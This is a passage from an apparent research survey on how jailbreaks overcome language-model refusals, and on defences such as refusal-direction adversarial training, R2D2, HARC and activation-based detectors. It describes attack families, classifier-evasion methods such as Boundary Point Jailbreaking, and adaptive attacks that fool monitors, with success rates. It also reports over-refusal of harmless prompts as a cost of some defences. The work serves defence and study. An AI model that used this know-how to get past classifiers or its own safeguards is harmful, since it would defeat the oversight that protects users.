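A jailbreak can disguise a request with much smaller changes than encoding it would require. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) jailbroke models by replacing a few words with near-synonyms that moved the request's representation towards those of harmless requests.

### What attackers use against deployed systems

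Research on open models usually tests a model alone. Commercial systems often add classifiers, separate models that check the user's message and the answer, so a jailbreak has to get past these as well as the model's own refusals. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, many of them built for systems with classifiers. Outside researchers submitted fifteen to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, five came from expert red-teaming organisations, and most of the rest came from published research.

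Nineteen of the 28 attacks use a cipher to disguise the text. A cipher can hide harmful content from a classifier that cannot decode it, which may explain why ciphers are common in this collection but so unsuccessful on small open models. The researchers label 13 of the 19 as also using at least one other technique, such as a persona, injected instructions or a disguised answer. A cipher might hide the harm while a persona makes the model more inclined to comply, so one prompt can work in two ways.

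Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured how much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak. They put jailbreaks around harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks and gave the resulting prompts to five Claude models. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss relative to the model's accuracy without a jailbreak, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as a loss of 33%.

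More capable models lost less performance. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model works through many steps by itself, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks can therefore still reduce performance on long tasks, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this when arguing that a system is safe.

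The loss also differs between the two kinds of jailbreak at the centre of the compliance hypothesis. GCG suffixes caused almost no loss, even for the weakest Claude model. The researchers cite an earlier study of older models by Nikolić and colleagues, in which attacks that rephrase the request, such as PAIR, sometimes caused losses of more than 90%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast supports the concern that some rewriting attacks succeed partly by changing what is requested.

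The strongest attack in the collection, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, optimises a string to put before a request so that the request gets past a classifier. The search uses only the classifier's responses, not its gradients. The researchers ran it against Anthropic's classifiers and then tested 25 harmful biology prompts on each of three protected models. The classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the prompts, and the attack reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The more complex ciphers got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third, and most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past it.

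Boundary Point Jailbreaking and GCG both use optimised strings, but they seem to work differently. GCG searches for a string that makes the answering model more likely to open with an affirmative reply, while Boundary Point Jailbreaking searches for one that lowers the classifier's score. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the answering model ignores the text added by Boundary Point Jailbreaking. If so, that text is not a compliance-inducing context for the model. Against a deployed system, an attacker may need one mechanism to get past the classifier and another to make the model comply.

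The study provides little evidence about how the jailbreaks overcome the model's own refusals. Its capability tests used harmless questions, which the models had little reason to refuse. Its evasion rates count prompts that the classifier did not block, whether or not the answer was harmful. Every jailbreak in the study could also be built without a language model, which excludes PAIR and other attacks that use one to rewrite each request. The large number of ciphers therefore reflects what attackers submitted and what the researchers chose to include, and does not show that rewriting has stopped working.

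### A taxonomy for testing

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, has tried to classify these varied attacks without first settling how they work inside a model. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four families by how the attacker manipulates the prompt. Perturbation attacks change the spelling or wording but keep the meaning. Encoding attacks disguise the text or wrap it in a structured format. Overt carriers openly tell the model to ignore its rules, or set up a role or template. Composition attacks combine or reorder parts of a prompt. The families divide into eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms.

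The taxonomy files each prompt only under its dominant technique, which lets different organisations label attacks consistently and check whether a benchmark leaves out a type of attack. But this hides combinations, such as a cipher with a persona. Attacks that rely mainly on social engineering are outside its scope, so it is of limited use for studying persuasion. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by contrast, makes persuasion one of the seven main families in its taxonomy.

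In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* applied the taxonomy to eight open models. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests in plain form and again under eleven attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average. It averaged 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for structured wrappers, but was between 12.0% and 14.9% for encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and both kinds of perturbation. The paper notes that the rate for encodings may be low because some models could not decode the request, not because they refused it.

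Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the attack and refused, failed to understand the prompt, or given answers that the automated judge could not decode. The benchmark results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a sign of robustness.

The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The second rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge rated only 18.7% of those answers as unsafe, and at that rate it would have rated at least 37.9% as unsafe even if all of them were safe. Clear refusals are probably easier to judge than the answers in the labelled set. But if the judge makes more mistakes on some attacks than on others, its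 errors could explain part of the difference between categories. For this reason, MLCommons (2026) recommends checking a judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, also criticises the MLCommons families for mixing how a prompt is constructed with how an attacker finds it. One category, for example, contains both optimised triggers and paraphrases that transfer between models. The survey separates these into meaningless sequences and rewordings, and treats automated search as a method that can produce either. This division is closer to the distinction between suffixes and rewritten requests, but it also describes only the prompt's text.

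Kirch and colleagues' method could help to show whether either classification matches what happens inside a model, which is still an open question. Researchers could hold out one attack at a time and test whether probes trained on other attacks in its category transfer to it better than probes trained on attacks from other categories. If they did not, a model's resistance to one attack would be a poor guide to its resistance to others in the same category.

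## Training models against the shared effect

Researchers can test the compliance hypothesis by training models. If different jailbreaks cause the same change inside a model, training it to refuse despite that change should protect it against attacks it wasn't trained on. If each kind of attack works differently, training against one kind should protect mainly against that kind. The test also has to include harmless requests, because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything.

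### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues built a training method on their claim that jailbreaks all suppress the refusal direction. They first tested the claim on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using 400 harmful requests and four attacks: GCG, PAIR, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates. For each attack, they kept the prompts that succeeded and averaged the change in activations at the last token of the user's turn. All four average changes pointed away from refusal, and their cosines were well above those for a control direction built from a random split of the same data.

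PAIR is one of the four attacks, but Yu and colleagues compared each attack with the refusal direction, not with the other attacks, so their result does not show what else the attacks have in common.

When the successful jailbreaks were run again with the activation along the refusal direction held at its average value for the plain requests, nearly all of them failed. As with other ways of restoring refusal, this does not show that the missing signal caused the jailbreaks. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than a point, but a multiple-choice test may not reveal whether a model would start to refuse harmless requests.

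The training method, refusal feature adversarial training, simulates the effect of an attack without running one. Every four training steps, the researchers recompute the refusal direction $r$ from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Half of the time, they subtract it from the activations of each harmful request in roughly the last three quarters of the layers, and train the model to refuse anyway. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, the loss is

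$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(y \mid x,\, h - r) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(y \mid x,\, h),$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. A further term trains the model to answer harmless requests as usual.

In the two-number example from the first section, $r$ is (3, 4). Subtracting it from the harmful request at (4, 7) gives (1, 3), the same point as one of the harmless requests. A model whose activations had only two numbers could not learn to refuse one request and answer the other. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so the model can learn to rely on other signs of harm that remain after the subtraction.

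The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three judges, before and after this training. The training used no attack prompts, so it included none of the attacks in the table except the last, which removes the refusal direction.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After | Gemma 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 7.6% | 41.1% | 5.8% | 28.7% | 5.2% |
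| GCG | 27.1% | 13.3% | 63.5% | 16.6% | 61.4% | 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 11.5% | 69.7% | 21.8% | 38.4% | 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 0.9% | 77.4% | 28.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1% | 5.5% | 72.9% | 6.5% | 26.2% | 9.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 21.1% | 92.8% | 18.8% |

Training against the shared effect cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR by similar proportions in each model: 51% and 62% on Llama, 74% and 69% on Mistral, and 81% and 77% on Gemma. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced them much less, leaving GCG at 28.3%, 57.5% and 54.7% on the three models, and PAIR at 29.1%, 43.4% and 29.5%. Against handwritten templates on Gemma, ordinary refusal training did as well, and success rates ended at 9.9% with either method.

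The method also takes little compute, with an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass through the model per training step. Training against fresh GCG suffixes takes 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes, about a thousand times as many in total. The paper's figure of 1,700 matches the ratio of forward passes alone.

### A shared mechanism or a shared final step

The compliance hypothesis predicts these results, but so does the weaker claim that the attacks all end with a weak refusal signal, which is all the training requires. Suppose a suffix weakens the signal by reducing the request's influence on the template tokens, while PAIR weakens it by making the request sound milder. A model that no longer depends on the signal would resist both attacks, even though they weaken it in different ways. The similar drops in success for GCG and PAIR therefore support a shared final step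 but leave open whether the attacks share a cause.

The final step may also be a by-product of how developers teach refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction of OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, to the training updates for the first token of each refusal. When refusals in the training data begin in the same few ways, the updates concentrate in a few directions, and removing those directions disables refusal. More varied openings spread the updates out and could make refusal harder to remove. The evidence comes from a single small model, but it suggests that many attacks have a common target partly because safety training gave models one stereotyped way to refuse.

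A second training method provides more detail on GCG. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also randomly removed the refusal direction during training, at random layers and tokens. They combined this with training the model to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, much like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. Testing the two parts separately on Llama-3-8B gave these attack success rates.

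| Training | GCG | Opening of a harmful answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 62% | 82.7% |
| With recovery examples only | 50% | 3.0% |
| With the refusal direction removed only | 50% | 83.7% |
| With both | 2% | 0.4% |

The results suggest that a GCG suffix can succeed either by suppressing the refusal direction or by producing an affirmative opening. The third version should have stopped suffixes that relied only on suppressing the direction, and the second should have stopped those that relied only on an affirmative opening. Half of the attacks survived each version, and almost none survived both. The figures are noisy, though, and ordinary refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to GCG than the original, which had a success rate of 24%.

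Xie and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who recompute the refusal direction during training. Xie and colleagues tried a version that does the same, and removing the direction still jailbroke the model on 75.8% of requests. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for the same kind of attack on the same base model. Xie and colleagues found recomputed directions unstable and preferred to fix one direction before training. The two teams also used different judges and requests, and neither team explains the gap.

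In the examples that Yu and colleagues published, the GCG suffixes that still worked after refusal feature adversarial training did so by pushing Llama-3-8B into Italian or slang. They suggest that the model was less sensitive to harm in such text because it differed so much from the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction. An attack can therefore escape the training by moving to text where the measured direction does not capture the difference between harmful and harmless.

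*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a model to have several directions that can each cause refusal alone, so that an attack would have to suppress all of them. The method is to find a refusal direction, train the model to refuse without it, then find the next direction and repeat the training with all the earlier ones suppressed.

### Training on one family of attacks

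The alternative is to train on real attack prompts. An early example is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, which *HarmBench* (2024) introduced along with a benchmark of harmful requests. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. If $t$ is the affirmative opening that GCG seeks and $x$ the prompt, the loss includes

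$$-\log\left(1 - p(t \mid x)\right) - \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x).$$

The first term directly opposes GCG's objective. The second trains the model toward a fixed refusal. The third, applied to ordinary conversations, preserves the model's usefulness.

The table compares the trained model with Zephyr 7B, which shares its base model but had no safety training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
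| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2's protection extended beyond GCG to templates, but hardly to attacks that rewrite the request. This is roughly what one would expect if suffixes and rewrites worked differently. The result for templates may mean less than it seems, because Zephyr rarely refused anything before this training. When the benchmark's standard requests were asked without a jailbreak, R2D2 cut harmful answers from 83.0% to 1.0%, and a model that learns to refuse at all will also refuse many requests that use templates.

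When Yu and colleagues applied R2D2 to other models, the pattern was weaker. On Mistral-7B it reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 22.7% and PAIR's from 69.7% to 39.5%. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate fell slightly more than GCG's, to 19.4% compared with 22.5%. Training on GCG can therefore reduce the success of rewriting attacks too, but on Mistral-7B PAIR succeeded almost twice as often after R2D2 as after refusal feature adversarial training.

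Even the protection against GCG can come from refusing too much. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated R2D2 on Mistral-7B and tested the model at several points in training. They used one set of GCG prompts made in advance, and also ran new GCG and AutoDAN attacks against each version of the model. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

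| Training step | GCG, prompts made in advance | GCG, run afresh | AutoDAN, run afresh | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% |

At step 50, the model resisted every attack but gave no useful answer to any of 60 everyday prompts. As it became useful again, it also became vulnerable. Changing a few directions in the step-500 model cut the success rate of the prepared GCG prompts from 25.0% to zero, but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 96.8%, so the same small part of the activations controlled both. Lan and colleagues also found that refusal stayed concentrated in about one direction throughout, so R2D2 had not given the model a second refusal mechanism. Their 25.0% GCG success rate at step 500 is far above the 5.5% in *HarmBench*. They trained only a small set of added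 weights and studied a single base model, which may explain some of the difference.

Later tests on unfamiliar attacks have been more favourable to a shared target. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which attention heads to rescale so that a model rejects attacks. It rejected 97.2% of attacks on average after training on GCG prompts alone, 98.3% after handwritten jailbreaks alone, 96.4% after plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% after all three. Training on jailbreaks was therefore unnecessary, which suggests that the defence strengthens a response the model already has to harm. The results fit a common weakness in refusal better than the need for a separate defence against each family of attacks. These are averages, so one attack could still get through. The defence also refused 10% to 11% of the harmless prompts in its over-refusal test, whichever family of prompts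 it was trained on.

Another approach is to vary the training attacks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training is difficult partly because realistic threats are hard to define. They break attacks into reusable skills and report that combining a few skills from earlier attacks explains new attacks well, and better as the collection of skills grows. Training on varied combinations of skills improved robustness to unseen attacks with few needless refusals, and covering more skills helped beyond the effect of adding more data. This suggests that jailbreaks have some skills in common, but that no single skill is shared by all of them. If so, training a model on one family of attacks would protect it against a new attack only to the extent that the two use the same skills.

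### Tying the harm signal to refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately, which suggests a different target for training. In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model so that both signals are strong on harmful requests. They measure four directions, two in the prompt and two in the answer.

| Direction | Where they read it | How they compute it |
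|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, prompt | Last token of the request | Harmful minus harmless requests |
| Refusal, prompt | Last token of the template | Harmful minus harmless requests |
| Harmfulness, answer | Average of the first 32 tokens | Harmful minus harmless answers |
| Refusal, answer | Average of the first 32 tokens | Refusals minus harmful answers |

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so Chua and colleagues obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction during generation. The harmfulness and refusal directions were close to perpendicular in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in both the prompt and the answer.

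They then looked at three kinds of successful jailbreak in that model. A persona template left the harm signal strong and the refusal signal weak. PAIR produced a refusal signal but a harm signal below that of harmless prompts. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, left both weak. Once the model had begun to answer, the persona and PAIR cases looked like ordinary harmful answers on both measures, and CodeAttack showed a weaker version of the same signals. The model seems to register the harm in its answer too late to stop.

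The PAIR result conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful jailbreaks suppress refusal before the answer begins. It fits He and colleagues' finding that PAIR often leaves a refusal head at nearly full strength. Yu and colleagues found that PAIR moved activations away from refusal, but they read those activations at the end of the user's turn. If that is where Zhao and colleagues found harm rather than refusal, Yu and colleagues' "refusal feature" may partly be a harm signal, and both they and Chua and colleagues would have found that PAIR lowers that signal. The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where PAIR prompts had moderate to high values on both measures in one of Chua and colleagues' analyses and a negative harm signal in another. Chua and colleagues did not study GCG.

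For the training, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. On a harmful request, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m = 0.5$. A request with a harm cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. On harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. The same terms apply to the two directions in the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

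Each term in this loss raises either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal regardless of the other, so the loss itself does not make refusal depend on harm. The two become linked because training raises both on the same requests. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much closer together in the layers that Chua and colleagues had trained and in later layers.

This training suits jailbreaks in which the model detects the harm but does not refuse. The persona template is the clearest case. Before the training, its prompts produced a harm signal but no refusal signal. Afterwards they produced both and resembled plain harmful requests.

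### Results by type of attack

Chua and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 and rescaled the average so that 0 means the safest possible answers and 1 means full compliance. The figures are therefore average scores, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 70B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 | 0.785 | 0.008 |
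| Persuasive paraphrases | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 | 0.788 | 0.005 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.000 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.688 | 0.242 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data did about as well as coupling against PAIR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama (0.047) and nearly as well on Qwen (0.157), so the large falls for PAIR and persuasive paraphrases are weaker evidence for coupling than they seem. However, ordinary training made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The gain from coupling was clearer for persuasive paraphrases on Qwen, where ordinary training reached only 0.275.

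The attack prompts also came from sets that other researchers had already released. PAIR normally adapts its prompts to the target, as it did against R2D2, so a fixed set is an easier test. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no adaptive attacks. They also found that an attacker with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### When the model does not register the harm

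Tying refusal to a model's harm signal does little to stop a disguised request that produces almost no such signal. CodeAttack shows this limit, since its prompts still resembled harmless ones in both smaller models after the training.

Chua and colleagues say this happens because the loss has little gradient where an activation is nearly perpendicular to the directions. That cannot be quite right, because a cosine changes fastest when the two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, and what the model learned about plainly worded harmful requests did not carry over to code.

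The directions in the answer should help here, because some harm signal returns as the model writes, but the evidence that they do is weak. On Llama, training on the answer's directions alone brought CodeAttack down to 0.220, compared with 0.270 for the prompt's directions alone and 0.290 for both. On Qwen, the prompt's directions alone did best, at 0.270. These are mostly single training runs, and differences of this size may be noise.

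The limit does not apply equally to every model or method. Xie and colleagues trained models to refuse without the refusal direction, which cut CodeAttack's success rate from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 89.6% to zero on Gemma-7B. On Mistral-7B, which its developers had released without specific safety training, the rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%. The Llama and Gemma models may have kept some sign of harm in requests disguised as code, which training could build on, but Xie and colleagues did not measure this.

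Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions. This would help with disguises developers already know about, but it would give up part of the original promise of protection against attacks never seen in training.

### The cost in harmless requests

The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model did not answer. This allows a rough comparison of needless refusals across methods, although the teams used different judges.

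| Training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Gemma 7B | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| R2D2, as run by Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| R2D2, as run by Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| HARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 3.5% |
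| HARC | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| HARC | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| HARC | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.4% | 3.5% |

R2D2 caused the most needless refusals, and the 20.0% on Mistral is close to the 22.8% that Lan and colleagues measured at the end of their run. Refusal feature adversarial training raised the rate on Mistral because of the refusal examples, not because it removed the direction, since ordinary refusal training gave the same 11.6%. Yu and colleagues included 150 XSTest prompts in the training data, which probably lowered their figures. Chua and colleagues trained on general conversations that did not overlap with XSTest, so their low rates on the two smaller models are more convincing. On CoCoNot, a second test of needless refusals, the rate for the largest Qwen model rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

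Xie and colleagues found that stronger training made the model refuse more harmless prompts. When they removed the refusal direction with a probability of 0.1 during training, Llama-3-8B refused 22.0% of a mixture of harmless prompts, and GCG succeeded 34% of the time. At 0.5, the figures were 28.5% and 2%. At 1, the model refused 49.5% of the harmless prompts, while GCG's success rate, already close to zero, could fall little further.

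## Detecting jailbreaks by their shared traces

A developer can monitor a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak instead of retraining the model. A detector that matches activations against those of known jailbreaks will catch a new attack only if that attack leaves the same trace. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary prompts look like and flags everything else, so it can catch attacks that leave different traces, as long as each trace is unusual. A matching detector that catches unfamiliar attacks is therefore better evidence for a shared mechanism than an anomaly detector that does the same.

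### JBShield's two concepts

The detector in *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a jailbreak prompt activates both a toxic concept, which plain harmful requests also activate, and a jailbreak concept, which makes the model more inclined to comply. To find the toxic concept, the researchers randomly paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted the activations at the last token, and took the strongest common direction in the differences. They found the jailbreak concept in the same way from jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones, so it is closely related to the jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues computed. Words such as "sure" and "yes" often align with the jailbreak concept, and words such as "danger" with the toxic one.

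For a new prompt $p$ with activation $h(p)$, JBShield computes two scores,

$$s_{\text{toxic}} = \cos\left(h(p) - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\; v_{\text{toxic}}\right), \qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}} = \cos\left(h(p) - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\; v_{\text{jailbreak}}\right),$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation of a group of prompts and each $v$ is a concept direction. The two scores can come from different layers. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

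In the two-number example from the first section, the harmless average is (2, 2) and the toxic direction would be about (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (4, 7) differs from the harmless average by (2, 5), which gives a toxic score of 0.97. The harmless request at (3, 1) differs by (1, −1) and scores −0.14. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic concept, while a jailbreak should score high on both the toxic and jailbreak concepts. After flagging a prompt, JBShield strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept in the activations, so that the model writes its own safe answer.

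Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report that JBShield detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 0.95 across five open models and nine attacks, and reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. These results are less informative about a shared mechanism than they seem. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that JBShield chooses a separate layer and computes a separate jailbreak direction for each family of attacks, using 30 examples from that family. It therefore assumes that the defender knows which kind of attack to expect. If all jailbreaks activated the same concept, a direction computed from a few families should also detect the others. Testing this would check the hypothesis more directly.

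JBShield was 98% accurate on ordinary GCG prompts for Llama-3-8B. But when Derya and Sunar designed an attack using knowledge of the detector, up to 53.4% of the attack's prompts in their main tests both evaded detection and produced harmful answers.

### A fingerprint from several layers

Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32) for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint, $f$. Plain harmful and harmless prompts each have a characteristic pattern across layers, and the prompts from the adaptive attack matched neither.

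RTV measures how unusual a fingerprint is with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average fingerprint of a group and $\Sigma$ describes how its 15 numbers vary together. Suppose the cosines at two layers usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at both layers has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at one layer and one below at the other has a distance of about 4.5, even though neither number is unusual alone.

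RTV measures how far a prompt is from the harmless group and from the harmful group, and flags it if it is too far from both. It lets plain harmful requests through, since the model should refuse those anyway. Derya and Sunar set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary prompts would cause a false alarm. RTV then caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield, and 81% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows its accuracy on nine other attacks, with 50 prompts each.

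| Attack | General idea | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 98% | 88% |
| PAIR | Rewritten request | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Templates refined by a genetic algorithm | 97% | 72% |
| SAA | Hand-written template with a suffix found by random search | 100% | 100% |
| Shared online | Prompts that users wrote | 91% | 96% |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 97% | 100% |
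| Puzzler | Indirect clues to the request | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | Translation | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | Encoding | 97% | 100% |

PAIR was the hardest attack for both detectors. Derya and Sunar explain that its fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that persuasive prompts often lower the harm score, while suffixes almost never do. The figures may overstate the problem because they count attack prompts rather than harmful answers. A PAIR prompt that the model would refuse may resemble a plain harmful request, in which case RTV would let it through but no harm would result.

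Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The result is encouraging, but all the experiments used one model, and the attacks only searched for suffixes. Since RTV already misses many fluent prompts, a rewriting attack might do better.

### Following a prompt through every layer

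Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, extend the idea to the whole network. Their detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt and finds the ten nearest harmless examples. If $m_j$ harmful examples are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one, the average position of the $k = 10$ harmless examples is

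$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

The lowest possible value is 5.5, when the ten nearest prompts are all harmless. If 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the value is 25.5. Repeating this at every layer gives the prompt's trajectory. An isolation forest then flags trajectories unlike those of harmless prompts. This algorithm scores how easily random splits of the data separate one point from the rest.

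Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expected harmless prompts to stay near other harmless prompts throughout, and jailbreaks to start near harmful prompts and drift towards harmless ones in later layers. They tested MTK on four open models and ten attacks, and measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random jailbreak gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. MTK averaged between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model. It did about equally well on GCG (0.93 to 0.98) and PAIR (0.92 to 0.98), whereas RTV's accuracy differed more between the two attacks.

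A version of GCG adapted to evade MTK both escaped detection and produced harmful answers with 17% of prompts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. Attacks adapted to each of four other detectors averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. The attacks on MTK could only approximate its score, so attacks with a better approximation might succeed more often.

Even consistent differences in activations may have little to do with how a jailbreak works. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports classifiers that separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones in eight models, from early layers onwards. Some were base models, which have no trained refusal for a jailbreak to weaken, so the classifiers there must have detected something else, perhaps the style of the prompts. Most of the jailbreaks set up a persona or told the model to ignore its rules, and none came from GCG or PAIR.

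Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to block jailbreaks. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, they skipped any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. However, they counted incoherent or truncated output as a successful defence, so the 78 were not necessarily all refusals.

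### Detection at realistic false-alarm rates

A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical, because almost all the prompts a deployed model receives are harmless. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested MTK and three other detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of published attacks. They first set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of instructions, much as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had done in some of their tests. On prompts from real users, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

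Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but detection fell. On Llama 2, MTK caught 42.9% of GCG prompts, down from 92.9% with the curated threshold, though there were only 42 such prompts. The table shows MTK's detection rates for eight of the twelve families at the new threshold.

| Attack family | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
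| GCG | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| PAIR | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| Persuasive paraphrases written by GPT-4 | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| Persuasive paraphrases written by Llama 2 | 24% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| SAA | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| DrAttack | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| Average of all twelve | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

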